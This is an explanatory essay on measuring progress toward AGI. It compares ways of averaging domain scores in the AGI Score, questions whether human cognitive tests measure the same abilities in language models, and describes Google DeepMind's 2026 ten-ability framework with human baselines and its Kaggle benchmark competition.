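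Reynolds's example weights seem to work against his argument. He complains that equal weighting is too lenient about missing memory, but his example gives storage less weight, and GPT-5's total rises by seven points. His sample score report shows a range of "52–61%" beside an equal-weight score of 58%, but the weights he lists put GPT-5 above that range. A zero in one domain can lower a weighted sum by no more than that domain's weight, so he tests lasting memory separately. Testers teach a system new material and check what it retains after one, three and seven days, in new sessions without tools. He combines this result with two other measures of stability using a geometric mean, because he thinks strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.55, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary average.

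Equal weights also don't give the domains equal influence on comparisons. Speed, storage and retrieval make up 30% of the AGI Score but contributed nothing to the 30-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, a later paper by Reynolds, adds that a gain of 0.05 isn't necessarily the same amount of improvement in two scores just because both have been put on a scale from zero to one.

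### Bottlenecks and the case for addition

Hendrycks and colleagues compare an artificial mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. Taken literally, the analogy suggests that the overall score should be at or near the lowest individual score, so it fits Fourati's measure better than their own total. Fourati adds that human abilities depend on each other. Poor working memory, for example, can hold back reasoning.

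But the evidence that human abilities are correlated doesn't show that losing one makes the others useless. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, and he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. Yet he scored above average on an intelligence test less than two years after the surgery. Memory was a bottleneck for living independently but not for solving the problems on the test. GPT-5 likewise got full marks for mathematics without any memory storage.

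Adding the scores also partly accounts for bottlenecks, because many of the tests require several abilities at once. Answering questions about a film requires vision, hearing and working memory, so a system that is weak in any of them also loses points on that test. Weak memory storage has less effect on the other scores, because most of those tests fit into one session.

Fourati also applies the geometric mean inside the domains. With his floor, GPT-5's score for reasoning falls from 70% to 19%, mainly because it failed the card-sorting test, which is worth a single point. He concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on its general ability. The same step can unreasonably treat a person's small deficit as total failure. Without the floor, a well-educated adult who can't tell which of two notes is higher, and so fails the one-point test of musical judgement, would get 0% for hearing and therefore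 0% overall.

The strongest practical argument for addition is that it limits how much a hard-to-grade domain can distort the score. For example, graders can disagree about whether ChatGPT's saved notes count as memory storage. If a grader accepted them and awarded GPT-5 the six storage points that mostly need only text, its AGI Score would rise from 57% to 63%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 58%. Addition is also easier to check, since a reader can trace every missing point to a particular test.

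Whether strengths should offset weaknesses depends on what the score is for. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* accepts a weighted sum as a description but rejects it where one failure rules out the intended use. If a company wants an assistant to learn its clients' habits over a year, skill at calculus can't make up for poor memory storage, but a company that wants help with single documents may not need storage at all. No value of *p* suits both companies, but both can use the profile of domain scores. If there is room for only two numbers, reporting the total with the lowest domain score ("57%, lowest domain 0%") shows a bottleneck without a new formula.

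### How to read a single percentage

GPT-5's distance from AGI depends on the averaging rule, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that it is 57% of the way there. On the arithmetic figures that Fourati uses, GPT-5 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4 and is still 42 points short, so about one and a half more gains of that size would reach 100%. On his own measure, GPT-5 scored 17 points higher and is still 76 points short, which is about four and a half more gains.

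Neither sum is a reliable forecast, because a gain in one domain can affect the two scores very differently. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for storage. Starting from the 57% profile, that change would raise the arithmetic total from 57% to 60% but his measure from 23% to about 54%.

The order of two systems stays the same under all weights and values of *p* only when one is at least as good as the other in every domain. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten, so GPT-4 can never rank ahead. When each system is better in some domains, the order can depend on the averaging rule. Fourati's appendix lists the results of several models on 17 benchmarks from a Google DeepMind report. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (about 58% to 56%) but a lower geometric mean (about 40% to 42%). The geometric mean is lower largely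 because GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, on which Claude scored 36.2%.

As long as every domain has some weight, a system scores 100% under any of these averaging rules only if it has full marks in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold for AGI at 100%, so it doesn't depend on their decision to add the domain scores. Their list of domains does affect who qualifies, since a list without storage would let in a system with no lasting memory. The averaging rule would matter if somebody lowered the threshold to 90%. The system with full marks in nine domains and no memory would then count as AGI by addition, while Fourati's measure would give it about 38%.

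## Whether human ability tests measure the same abilities in AI models

Every averaging rule treats the domain scores as correct. The scores depend on the assumption that a task that isolates an ability in people isolates the same ability in a model. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt tests that psychologists designed to separate mental abilities, to find out whether AI systems "possess the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have". They prefer these tests to broad tasks, on which a system might use a strength to compensate for a weakness.

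The Levels of AGI depend much less on the assumption that human ability tests measure the same abilities in AI models, because Morris and colleagues grade what a system can do, not how it does it. A translation, for example, can be judged by its quality regardless of what produced it. The AGI Score needs the assumption because it includes tasks such as repeating digits and sorting cards. These tasks matter mainly because, in people, they indicate abilities that many other tasks require.

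### Digit span in people and in models

The digit span test measures working memory by having people repeat a string of digits they have just heard, but a model only has to copy the string from its input.

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave this test to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All ten repeated nine digits, the longest string in the test, which only 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 can do. But Gemini Nano, a small Google model designed to run on a device's own chip, repeated only three digits in reverse, which about 98% of people can do. It scored at the 99.6th percentile forwards and the 2nd percentile backwards. Fewer than one in 1,000 people in the test's reference sample have such a wide gap.

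A long forward span in a person is good evidence that they can also reverse a fairly long string, because both tasks draw on the same limited memory. Nano's long forward span was evidence only that it could copy. The larger models reversed seven or eight digits, so they could do more than copy, but they too had the string in their input. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their text versions gave the models an advantage for this reason.

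### Clinical test batteries given to models

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues turned most of the tasks in the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV) into prompts, and clinical psychologists marked the answers. Nine of the ten models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile for working memory, and eight scored at or above the 98th for verbal comprehension. Of the six models that could handle images, five scored below the 1st percentile for perceptual reasoning, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached the 10th. The researchers left out the speed tests because they saw no way to give them faithfully, so no model received an IQ.

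Developers have long since replaced these models, but their low perceptual scores raise the question of whether picture puzzles measure reasoning in AI models, including newer ones. A person with good eyesight who scores at the 0.1th percentile on such puzzles has trouble with reasoning, but a model with the same score may have misread the pictures, in which case the puzzles tested its vision.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tried to separate the two explanations. They gave ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three tests that clinicians use with patients. Two of these, Raven's matrices and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, are also used in the AGI Score. The third tests spatial working memory. The player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not held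 it before, so a good player remembers which boxes are no longer worth opening. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced for avoidable mistakes. A player who finds every token but makes four such mistakes in 40 guesses scores 1 × (1 − 4/40) = 0.9.

A language model has no record of its earlier moves unless the tester supplies one, so the researchers put the full history of the game in the prompt. They accept that the models then have to use the information but not remember it. Eleven people averaged 0.90 without a history and 0.98 with one, so remembering was the hard part for them. Several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version even with the history. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the picture, although the description contained no new information.

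The errors also differed. Weaker models often named boxes that did not exist or gave answers that made no sense, which suggests they had misread the picture or the instructions. Stronger models more often reopened boxes they should have ruled out. A single score for "working memory" would combine both kinds of failure.

Raven's matrices showed a similar mismatch. People answered about 44% of the text version correctly, compared with 81% of the picture version, while the models did better on text. If both versions measured the same reasoning ability in people and models, the version that was harder for people should also have been harder for models. The comparison is rough, because only nine people took the text version and the picture score comes from an earlier study. Still, chance alone does not easily explain why people and models did worse on different versions.

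### General factors in model scores

Psychologists can also look for human abilities in AI models by treating each model as a person taking a battery of tests. If the tests separate abilities in models as they do in people, scores on two reasoning tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a knowledge test.

Ilić and Gignac applied the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities to language models' scores from a public leaderboard in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023; final version in *Intelligence*, 2024). They sorted 12 tests into four of the theory's broad abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. All the tests correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. But a statistical model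 with four separate abilities produced negative variances, which are impossible and show that the structure doesn't suit the data. A version with one general factor and one combined factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably.

Ilić and Gignac used HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, as one of their tests of fluid reasoning. It correlated at 0.95 with a reading test, but at only 0.45 with a set of mathematics problems that they had also classed as fluid reasoning. This may reflect a weakness in HellaSwag more than in the theory, and they call their reasoning tests "at best, acceptable". They also had no tests of vision, short-term memory or speed.

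Other researchers have found a main factor that ranges from moderate to overwhelming in strength. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Burnell and colleagues, reported three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used a related method, principal component analysis, to reduce model scores to a few dimensions. Krakauer applied the same method to models from different periods in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford master's thesis by Kearns, compared several methods on one set of tasks.

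| Study | Models | Tests | Variation the largest factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Kearns | a large leaderboard sample | 19 tasks from one collection | 72% of shared variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40–50% of the variation in test scores. The figures for models are not strictly comparable with each other, because two include only the variation that the tests share. Haznitrama and colleagues also found one general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

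Progress over time can produce a strong general factor, so finding one does not prove that models have one underlying ability. Suppose two old models score 20 and 30 on a first test and 30 and 20 on a second, while two new models score 80 and 90 on the first and 90 and 80 on the second. Within each generation, the model that is better at one test is worse at the other. Across all four models, though, scores on the two tests correlate at 0.95.

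Krakauer therefore analysed each period separately. On four benchmarks, the main factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for only 64% among those released since September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. He suggests that abilities are becoming more specialised, but says he can't confirm the change statistically. The last group contains only four models, so the main factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests are unrelated, and by chance it usually accounts for much more.

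Model size may also explain why scores on different tasks correlate, since larger models tend to do better at most things. People have no equivalent of a parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside a model). Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and their general factor. Kearns argues that such factors are often little more than proxies for size. When he adjusted the scores on his 19 tasks for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the pattern.

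Kearns also found that the single large factor split into two of similar weight when he included model size in the analysis and rescaled the scores so that a rise from 90% to 95% counted for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. Rescaling the scores without including size produced nearly the same split. The number of abilities a model appears to have can therefore depend on how a researcher scales its scores.

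Even a robust general factor could reflect either intelligence or achievement. A model trained on more text would do better on most tests whether it had learned to reason or had only absorbed more answers. Ilić and Gignac therefore called their factor "artificial general ability" and left the question undecided. Krakauer mistakenly expands their abbreviation, AGA, as "Artificial General Achievement" and presents achievement as their conclusion.

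*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and claims that a general factor in models has nothing in common with the human one. It presents this as a theorem that derives the factor from training data, architecture, sensitivity to prompts and how models split text into tokens. The formula names these causes without measuring them, so it doesn't establish the claim. The paper also emphasizes that eight models all got full marks on a 50-item test, and puts the odds of this happening by chance at about 1 in 10¹²⁰. That calculation assumes the models were guessing, with a 50% chance of getting each item right, but a simpler explanation is that the test was too easy for them.

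Gignac and another psychologist, E. T. Szodorai, proposed in 2024 that AGI should mean the pattern of positive correlations itself, as "general intelligence" does in research on people. This definition can't grade an individual system, because a correlation can only be measured across a group of models. A group of weak models could show AGI by this standard, and the evidence for it could disappear if some of them became much better at mathematics than at anything else.

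Galatzer-Levy and colleagues concluded from their Wechsler results that the usual positive correlation between abilities disappears once visual tests are included. Low visual scores alone don't show this, because a correlation depends on whether the models that do better on one test also do better on another. In their published scores for the six models that could process images, the correlation between verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning is about 0.49, which is typical of people. The correlation between working memory and perceptual reasoning is close to zero. With only six models, most of them near the bottom of the visual scale, neither figure means much.

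### Training data, norms and prompts

If a model saw a test during training, a problem researchers call contamination, its score partly measures its memory of the answers. On psychological tests, knowing how the test works can also help as much as knowing the answers. For example, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test depends on people not expecting the sorting rule to change. Psychology textbooks describe the change, so a model trained on them may expect it.

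A percentile needs a reference group that took the same test under the same conditions. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues ranked models against people aged 25 to 29, but the people heard the digits while the models read them. Haznitrama and colleagues tested people on their own versions of the tests, which is better practice, but nine or 11 people are far too few for percentiles. Google DeepMind's 2026 plan includes collecting larger human baselines.

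Norms based on machines would be even harder to establish, because it isn't clear what counts as one member of the population, a problem that doesn't arise with people. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models, many of them slight variants of each other. They cut these to 591 by dropping models with nearly the same scores, and later those with the same parameter count and similar names. Larger samples gave much the same results, so the filtering didn't distort their study. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes much faster than the human one.

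*Prompts.* Rephrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's score substantially. The form of the answer also matters. In the text version of Raven's matrices, Haznitrama and colleagues first let the models choose from eight options and then had them write the answer themselves:

| Model | Correct with eight options | Correct when writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
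| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 ranked last of the three models in one format and first in the other, on the same 200 puzzles. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning for the other two models, which may have affected the ranking, but it was off in both formats.

Some models also score inconsistently when the same test is repeated. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easier picture version of the box game, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical runs, so a single run could easily have made it look either competent or incompetent. Instructions written for people can also cause problems. On the Wechsler tests, some models responded to "Listen" by saying that they were listening, and others objected that they could not hear.

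### Disputes about the theory itself

Psychologists disagree about what the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes, even in people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2019 article by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, among others, on its limitations.

One disagreement is over whether a single capacity causes the general factor. Krakauer distinguishes this claim from the statistical pattern of correlated test scores, which almost everyone accepts. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern could also arise if each test drew on a different sample of many small processes, since any two tests would share some of them. A more recent theory holds that abilities become correlated because they help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more from mathematics books. On either account, the factor summarises how people differ and isn't something that a machine could have or lack.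 Supporters can point out that separate test batteries yield general factors that correlate above 0.95, and that the factor predicts school and job performance. These findings are good reasons to use the factor with people, but they don't show what causes it.

It is also unclear whether the theory's broad abilities are distinct. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which reading and writing correlated at 0.91 with specialised knowledge, after allowing for measurement error. The two may therefore be one ability that looks like two because the tests use different kinds of question. The AGI Score gives reading and writing 10 points and general knowledge another 10. Some psychologists also regard fluid reasoning and the general factor as essentially the same thing, which would make it odd for the AGI Score to give reasoning no more weight than speed.

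Factor analysis can only detect abilities that vary between people, so a list of abilities based on it may leave out ones that everyone has and needs. For example, every healthy adult knows that a cup still exists when somebody puts it in a cupboard. Adult intelligence tests therefore don't cover this knowledge and no factor represents it, but a machine could lack it.

### Varying the tests and predicting new tasks

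The AGI Score partly avoids these problems because it isn't tied to a fixed set of questions, so testers can replace any that a model has memorised. Haznitrama and colleagues generated their text matrices with a program so that the models could not have seen them. Testers can also vary the wording, answer format and medium. A result that holds across these changes is less likely to depend on one prompt.

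This helps with contamination and prompts but not with digit span, because any new string a tester invents will also be in the model's input. For that kind of problem, testers have to change what the task demands, for example by asking about the digits in a later session, as the AGI Score does for its storage domain.

Another reply is that a test needn't work the same way in people and machines as long as its results are useful. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, explain why similar results reveal little about how a system works. Their example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments and that predicts people's choices well. On one task from those experiments, ordinary language models given only a description of it came close to Centaur's accuracy. Da Pelo and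 colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mental processes from human-level results. Testers can avoid this fallacy and still check whether a model's score on a battery predicts how it will do on tasks outside the battery.

Ruan and colleagues had some success with this approach in 2024. They reduced 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks to three numbers per model, which predicted results on other, more complex tasks better than the models' size or the computing power used to train them. However, the three numbers did not correspond to recognisable abilities, and Kearns argues that the main one was again largely a proxy for size.

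Kearns wanted estimates that predict well and make sense as abilities. He left out one of his 19 tasks at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the models with the weakest 80% of scores on the missing task to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with his estimates, 1.47 with estimates from Ruan's method, and 3.56 with model size alone.

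Both kinds of estimate therefore predicted performance far better than size did. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task about the order of events. Kearns's method was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks. All the tasks came from the same collection of short questions with checkable answers, so his test provides little evidence about whether such estimates would predict performance on a month-long project.

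The two models that Hendrycks and colleagues graded are too few for this kind of test of the AGI Score. The test would need scores in all ten domains for a few dozen models, along with those models' results on work outside the battery, such as keeping a client's accounts for several weeks. If the memory storage score predicted those results better than the total score or the model's size did, it would be reasonable to say that the domain measures something real in machines, though not necessarily what psychologists measure in people.

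## Google DeepMind's ten cognitive abilities and human baselines

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a way to get the large human samples that earlier comparisons of models with people had lacked. The paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, has 13 authors, including Shane Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris, who had worked on the Levels of AGI, and Isaac Galatzer-Levy, whose team had given the Wechsler tests to language models. They argue that existing benchmarks, including the AGI Score, don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They propose a list of ten cognitive abilities, which they call faculties, and a procedure for comparing an AI system with people on each one.

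### The ten abilities

| Ability | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | taking in and processing sensory information | recognising and counting objects, understanding speech |
| Generation | producing outputs such as text, speech and actions | writing code, operating a computer |
| Attention | focusing on what matters | ignoring distractions, noticing a sudden change |
| Learning | gaining knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction | picking up a language, copying a demonstration |
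| Memory | storing and retrieving information over time | knowing facts, remembering to buy milk at the shop |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions | deduction, analogy, finding the likeliest explanation |
| Metacognition | knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | judging how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | directing behaviour towards a goal | planning, suppressing a habit, switching between tasks |
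| Problem solving | finding effective solutions in a particular domain | mathematics, everyday physics, scientific discovery |
| Social cognition | interpreting social information and responding appropriately | reading facial expressions, negotiating, persuading |

The researchers treat the first eight as building blocks and the last two as combinations of them. A mechanic repairing an engine, for example, has to see what is wrong, remember similar faults, plan the repair and carry it out.

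Google DeepMind drew its list of ten abilities from decades of psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models. The AGI Score uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which has a narrower base because it grew out of correlations between people's test scores. Google DeepMind's wider base lets it include abilities that all healthy adults share, such as knowing that a cup in a closed cupboard still exists, which it puts under problem solving.

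Google DeepMind calls its list of ten cognitive abilities a starting point, and only hypothesises that it captures what a highly general and capable system needs. Other lists would also be consistent with the research. The company acknowledges that scientists still disagree about human cognition and that some human abilities may not matter for AI.

Some of the boundaries between abilities are also unclear. The list puts the control of attention under attention, although psychologists often count it as an executive function. Learning and memory are hard to separate. The researchers suggest that a system that recalls old facts but can't learn a correction has a learning problem, while one that learns the correction and later loses it has a memory problem.

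Like the Levels of AGI, the list describes what a system can do, not how it does it. It doesn't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because these are mechanisms of the human brain. It also treats text as a separate form of perception, since a language model receives text directly rather than through eyes or ears. But the researchers think an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

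### The three stages

In the first stage, testers run the system on a broad set of tasks for each ability. Each task should isolate one ability, so that a failure shows which ability is weak. The questions should stay private to prevent contamination, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people but hard for machines, and others should test the limits of human ability. The formats should also vary, which is sensible because GPT-5 went from last to first among three models when Haznitrama and colleagues changed the answer format of a matrix puzzle.

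In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The researchers want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma, because real-world tasks often need knowledge that people gain through schooling and by adulthood. They don't specify a sample size or a country. The share of adults who have finished secondary school varies widely between countries, so the choice of country could change a system's percentile.

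In the third stage, testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each ability. The ten percentiles form the system's cognitive profile and are not added into a single score.

### An example for metacognition

Suppose testers give 1,000 adults two tasks that measure metacognition. In the first, people answer quiz questions and say how confident they are in each answer. Their score falls as the gap between confidence and accuracy grows. In the second, they look for mistakes in their own earlier work, and their score is the percentage they find. The AI system does both tasks under the same conditions.

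| Task | People's average | Standard deviation | System's score | Distance from people's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judging confidence | 80 | 10 | 70 | −1 standard deviation |
| finding mistakes | 60 | 20 | 90 | +1.5 standard deviations |

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. Because the two tasks have different spreads, the testers convert each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the average, then take the mean of the two results. The system gets (−1 + 1.5) / 2 = +0.25. The testers do the same for every person and count how many score lower than the system. If the scores follow a bell curve and the two tasks correlate at 0.5, the system scores higher than about 610 of the 1,000 people, which puts it at the 61st percentile for metacognition.

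This figure doesn't show that the system is at the 16th percentile for judging confidence and the 93rd for finding mistakes. The figure also depends on the weights. If the testers count the confidence task twice, the system's mean becomes (−1 − 1 + 1.5) / 3 = −0.17, and it beats only about 425 people. The same answers then put it below the human median instead of above it.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* leaves the choice of method open. It describes combining the task scores as the simplest approach but suggests that item response theory could be more robust. This statistical method estimates a test-taker's ability from which questions they get right and how hard each question is.

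They also want testers to report how uncertain each result is. If the system's confidence score varied between 66 and 74 when testers repeated the task, its percentile under equal weights would vary between the 52nd and the 70th. It is harder to calculate the uncertainty from other sources, such as badly written prompts or tasks that don't isolate the intended ability.

### Profiles without a threshold for AGI

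The researchers don't set a threshold for AGI. They describe three profiles a system might have:

- Below the human median on one or more abilities, a system has significant weaknesses and is likely to struggle in at least some real situations.
- Above the median on all ten, it is likely to do well in many real situations.
- At the 99th percentile on all ten, it can match almost anyone in the sample.

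Even for the third profile, they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They mention a somewhat stronger test, in which the system must match the best score in the sample on every ability. But each of those scores comes from a single person and might be very different in another sample.

The second profile is harder to achieve than it sounds because the system must match at least half of the sample on every ability, and most people are not above the median on everything. If the ten abilities correlated at 0.5, roughly typical of human mental tests, about one person in 11 would be above the median on all of them. If they were unrelated, the figure would be one in 1,024.

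The researchers do say that a system clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence if it lags behind people on any of the ten abilities. By contrast, the Levels of AGI require a standard only on "most" tasks, so a system could in principle reach Competent AGI while being poor at social cognition.

The 2026 plan builds on the Levels but doesn't match profiles to levels. There is no simple conversion, because the two schemes use different comparison groups. From Level 2 up, the Levels compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 plan compares it with a broad sample of people. The difference matters little for attention, which few people train as a separate skill, but much more for specialist knowledge such as medicine, which most people in a broad sample have never studied.

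### Two lists of ten

Hendrycks and colleagues also divide human ability into ten parts for the AGI Score, but the two lists overlap only partly.

| AGI Score domain | Where it falls in Google DeepMind's list |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | memory |
| Reading and writing | perception, generation |
| Mathematics | reasoning, problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | mostly reasoning and problem solving |
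| Working memory | executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | learning, memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | mostly memory |
| Visual processing | mostly perception |
| Auditory processing | perception, generation |
| Speed | outside the ten |

Both lists cover seeing, hearing, language, memory and reasoning. Mathematics is a full domain in the AGI Score, whereas Google DeepMind splits it between mathematical reasoning and mathematical problem solving. Its researchers leave speed out of their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want testers to measure it separately, since a system that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute.

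The AGI Score has no domain for metacognition or attention, and it covers social cognition mainly through the two points for theory of mind. Social cognition is one of the ten abilities in Google DeepMind's list, where it also includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception.

The two groups even disagree about whether humans have some abilities. The AGI Score includes points for generating images. Google DeepMind's researchers give direct image generation as an example of something AI can do and people can't, and leave it out of their list for now.

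Much of the difference comes from the groups' sources. Jolakoski and colleagues reproduce a list of 16 broad abilities from CHC theory. It includes smell, touch and bodily movement but not metacognition, attention or social cognition, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not have taken those three from it. Researchers can also divide up abilities differently when they use the same source. For example, Jolakoski and colleagues reduced the AGI Score's ten domains to two for their own mathematical model.

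So the number ten has no special significance. Each list reflects choices about what to count as a separate ability, and these choices affect results. GPT-5 earned only three of the ten points for speed, a weakness that would not appear in any of Google DeepMind's ten percentiles. The AGI Score would hardly change if a model judged its own confidence poorly, except where this led it to invent facts. A cognitive profile has no total, so adding an ability doesn't change the other results, but it does make it harder for a system to be above the median on everything.

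### The Kaggle competition

Google DeepMind's researchers found large gaps in the available tests, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good existing tests were public, so models might have seen the answers. To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a competition with Kaggle, a Google-owned website that hosts data science contests. When it announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google invited people to spend the period from 17 March to 16 April 2026 designing tests for those four abilities or for executive functions. The $200,000 in prizes consisted of two awards of $10,000 for each of the five abilities and four grand prizes of $25,000.

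In their talk *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, Kaggle employees Kang and Aaron (2026) explained the reasons for asking outsiders. AI researchers are a tiny group compared with the people whose work AI is supposed to help, and they don't know what most of those people would want to test. Kang gave an example from outside the competition, a wastewater engineer in Turkey who built a benchmark from 20 years of experience, including knowledge of fatal accidents. He also said that judging innovation and creativity still required human experts, and that getting them to agree took work.

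nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that Eros GenAI won one of the grand prizes for GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats a complaint from the online forum Hacker News that another winning entry was plainly AI-generated. The article is weak evidence because it is an opinion piece that promotes certain software-building platforms, and it neither names nor quotes the entry. Even if the complaint is true, the entry could still contain a useful test.

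Turn Bench, a set of eight simple turn-based games, won one of the prizes for executive functions, as one of its two designers recounts in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. In one run, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time, and it kept building even after writing that this was a critical mistake. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which and notice when the pattern reverses.

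The designer tried the games on five people, who found them easy. This shows the games are not unreasonably hard, but it doesn't provide a human baseline.

Another entry for executive functions tested planning by asking models to draw up staff rotas with 105 to 3,360 slots. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) explains that a standard program can calculate the best possible rota, so each answer gets a score from 0 to 100.

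| Model | Small rotas | Medium rotas | Large rotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| average of all models tested | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 |

GPT-5.4 was much better than Claude Opus 4.6 on medium rotas but worse on large ones, so the result for "planning" depends on the size of the problem. The scores also measure distance from a perfect answer, not from human performance. On a rota with thousands of slots, the median person without software might score below 31.2, GPT-5.4's weakest result. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry for metacognition that ranked seven models, has the same problem. Its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58, which might not be poor if most people scored 0.5.

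The profiles in Google DeepMind's paper are hypothetical, and it isn't clear whether the company has since collected its large human sample or profiled a real model. In November 2026 it released another test on Kaggle. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes this test without mentioning a human baseline. The test has 544 simple questions in groups of four similar ones, and it measures whether a model gets all four right on repeated attempts. The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.6% on the stricter measure.

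The new test follows part of the March plan, since 432 of its questions are private. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which shows a weakness in one of the ten abilities. But people make careless mistakes too, and without a human sample nobody can say what percentile a score of 85.6% represents.

### Tools, real work and creativity

A system's percentile depends on what testers count as part of the system. Kang described how another AI company objected to its results on a Kaggle benchmark, reran the test and got much better results. The company had used a feature that compresses a model's earlier work to save space, while Kaggle had not turned that feature on for any model.

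Google DeepMind's researchers favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and testers may not be able to separate them. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, ban external tools when testing memory storage.

The researchers admit that, under their approach, the same model seems more intelligent with better software around it. They propose at least giving human participants the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but a history quiz taken with internet search would still not measure memory.

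Turn Bench's designer finds it odd to attribute cognitive abilities to language models at all, but accepts that models do things we would attribute to such abilities in a person. The plan largely avoids this problem because it defines abilities by their results. The designer also points out that a score depends on how well the prompt brings out what a model can do, and suggests testing each model with many prompts.

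The designer also doubts whether such scores predict performance at real work, and concedes that Turn Bench provides no evidence that they do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* makes the same concession about its ten abilities. It predicts, for example, that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, but says that researchers still have to demonstrate such links. It adds that cognitive tests can't replace trials of a system in the job it will do.

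In February 2026, a month before the paper came out, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, associated the arrival of AGI with "true creativity", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). He meant that a system should be able to ask the right scientific questions as well as answer them. The paper leaves creativity off its list because people disagree about how to define and judge it, but it includes related abilities, such as switching between ways of thinking and forming new scientific hypotheses.

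Hassabis has also proposed a pass-fail test. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), he would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Probably nobody in a representative sample of 1,000 adults could do that, so a system could reach the 99th percentile on all ten abilities and still fail his test.

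## GPT-6 Astra judged by several definitions in September 2026

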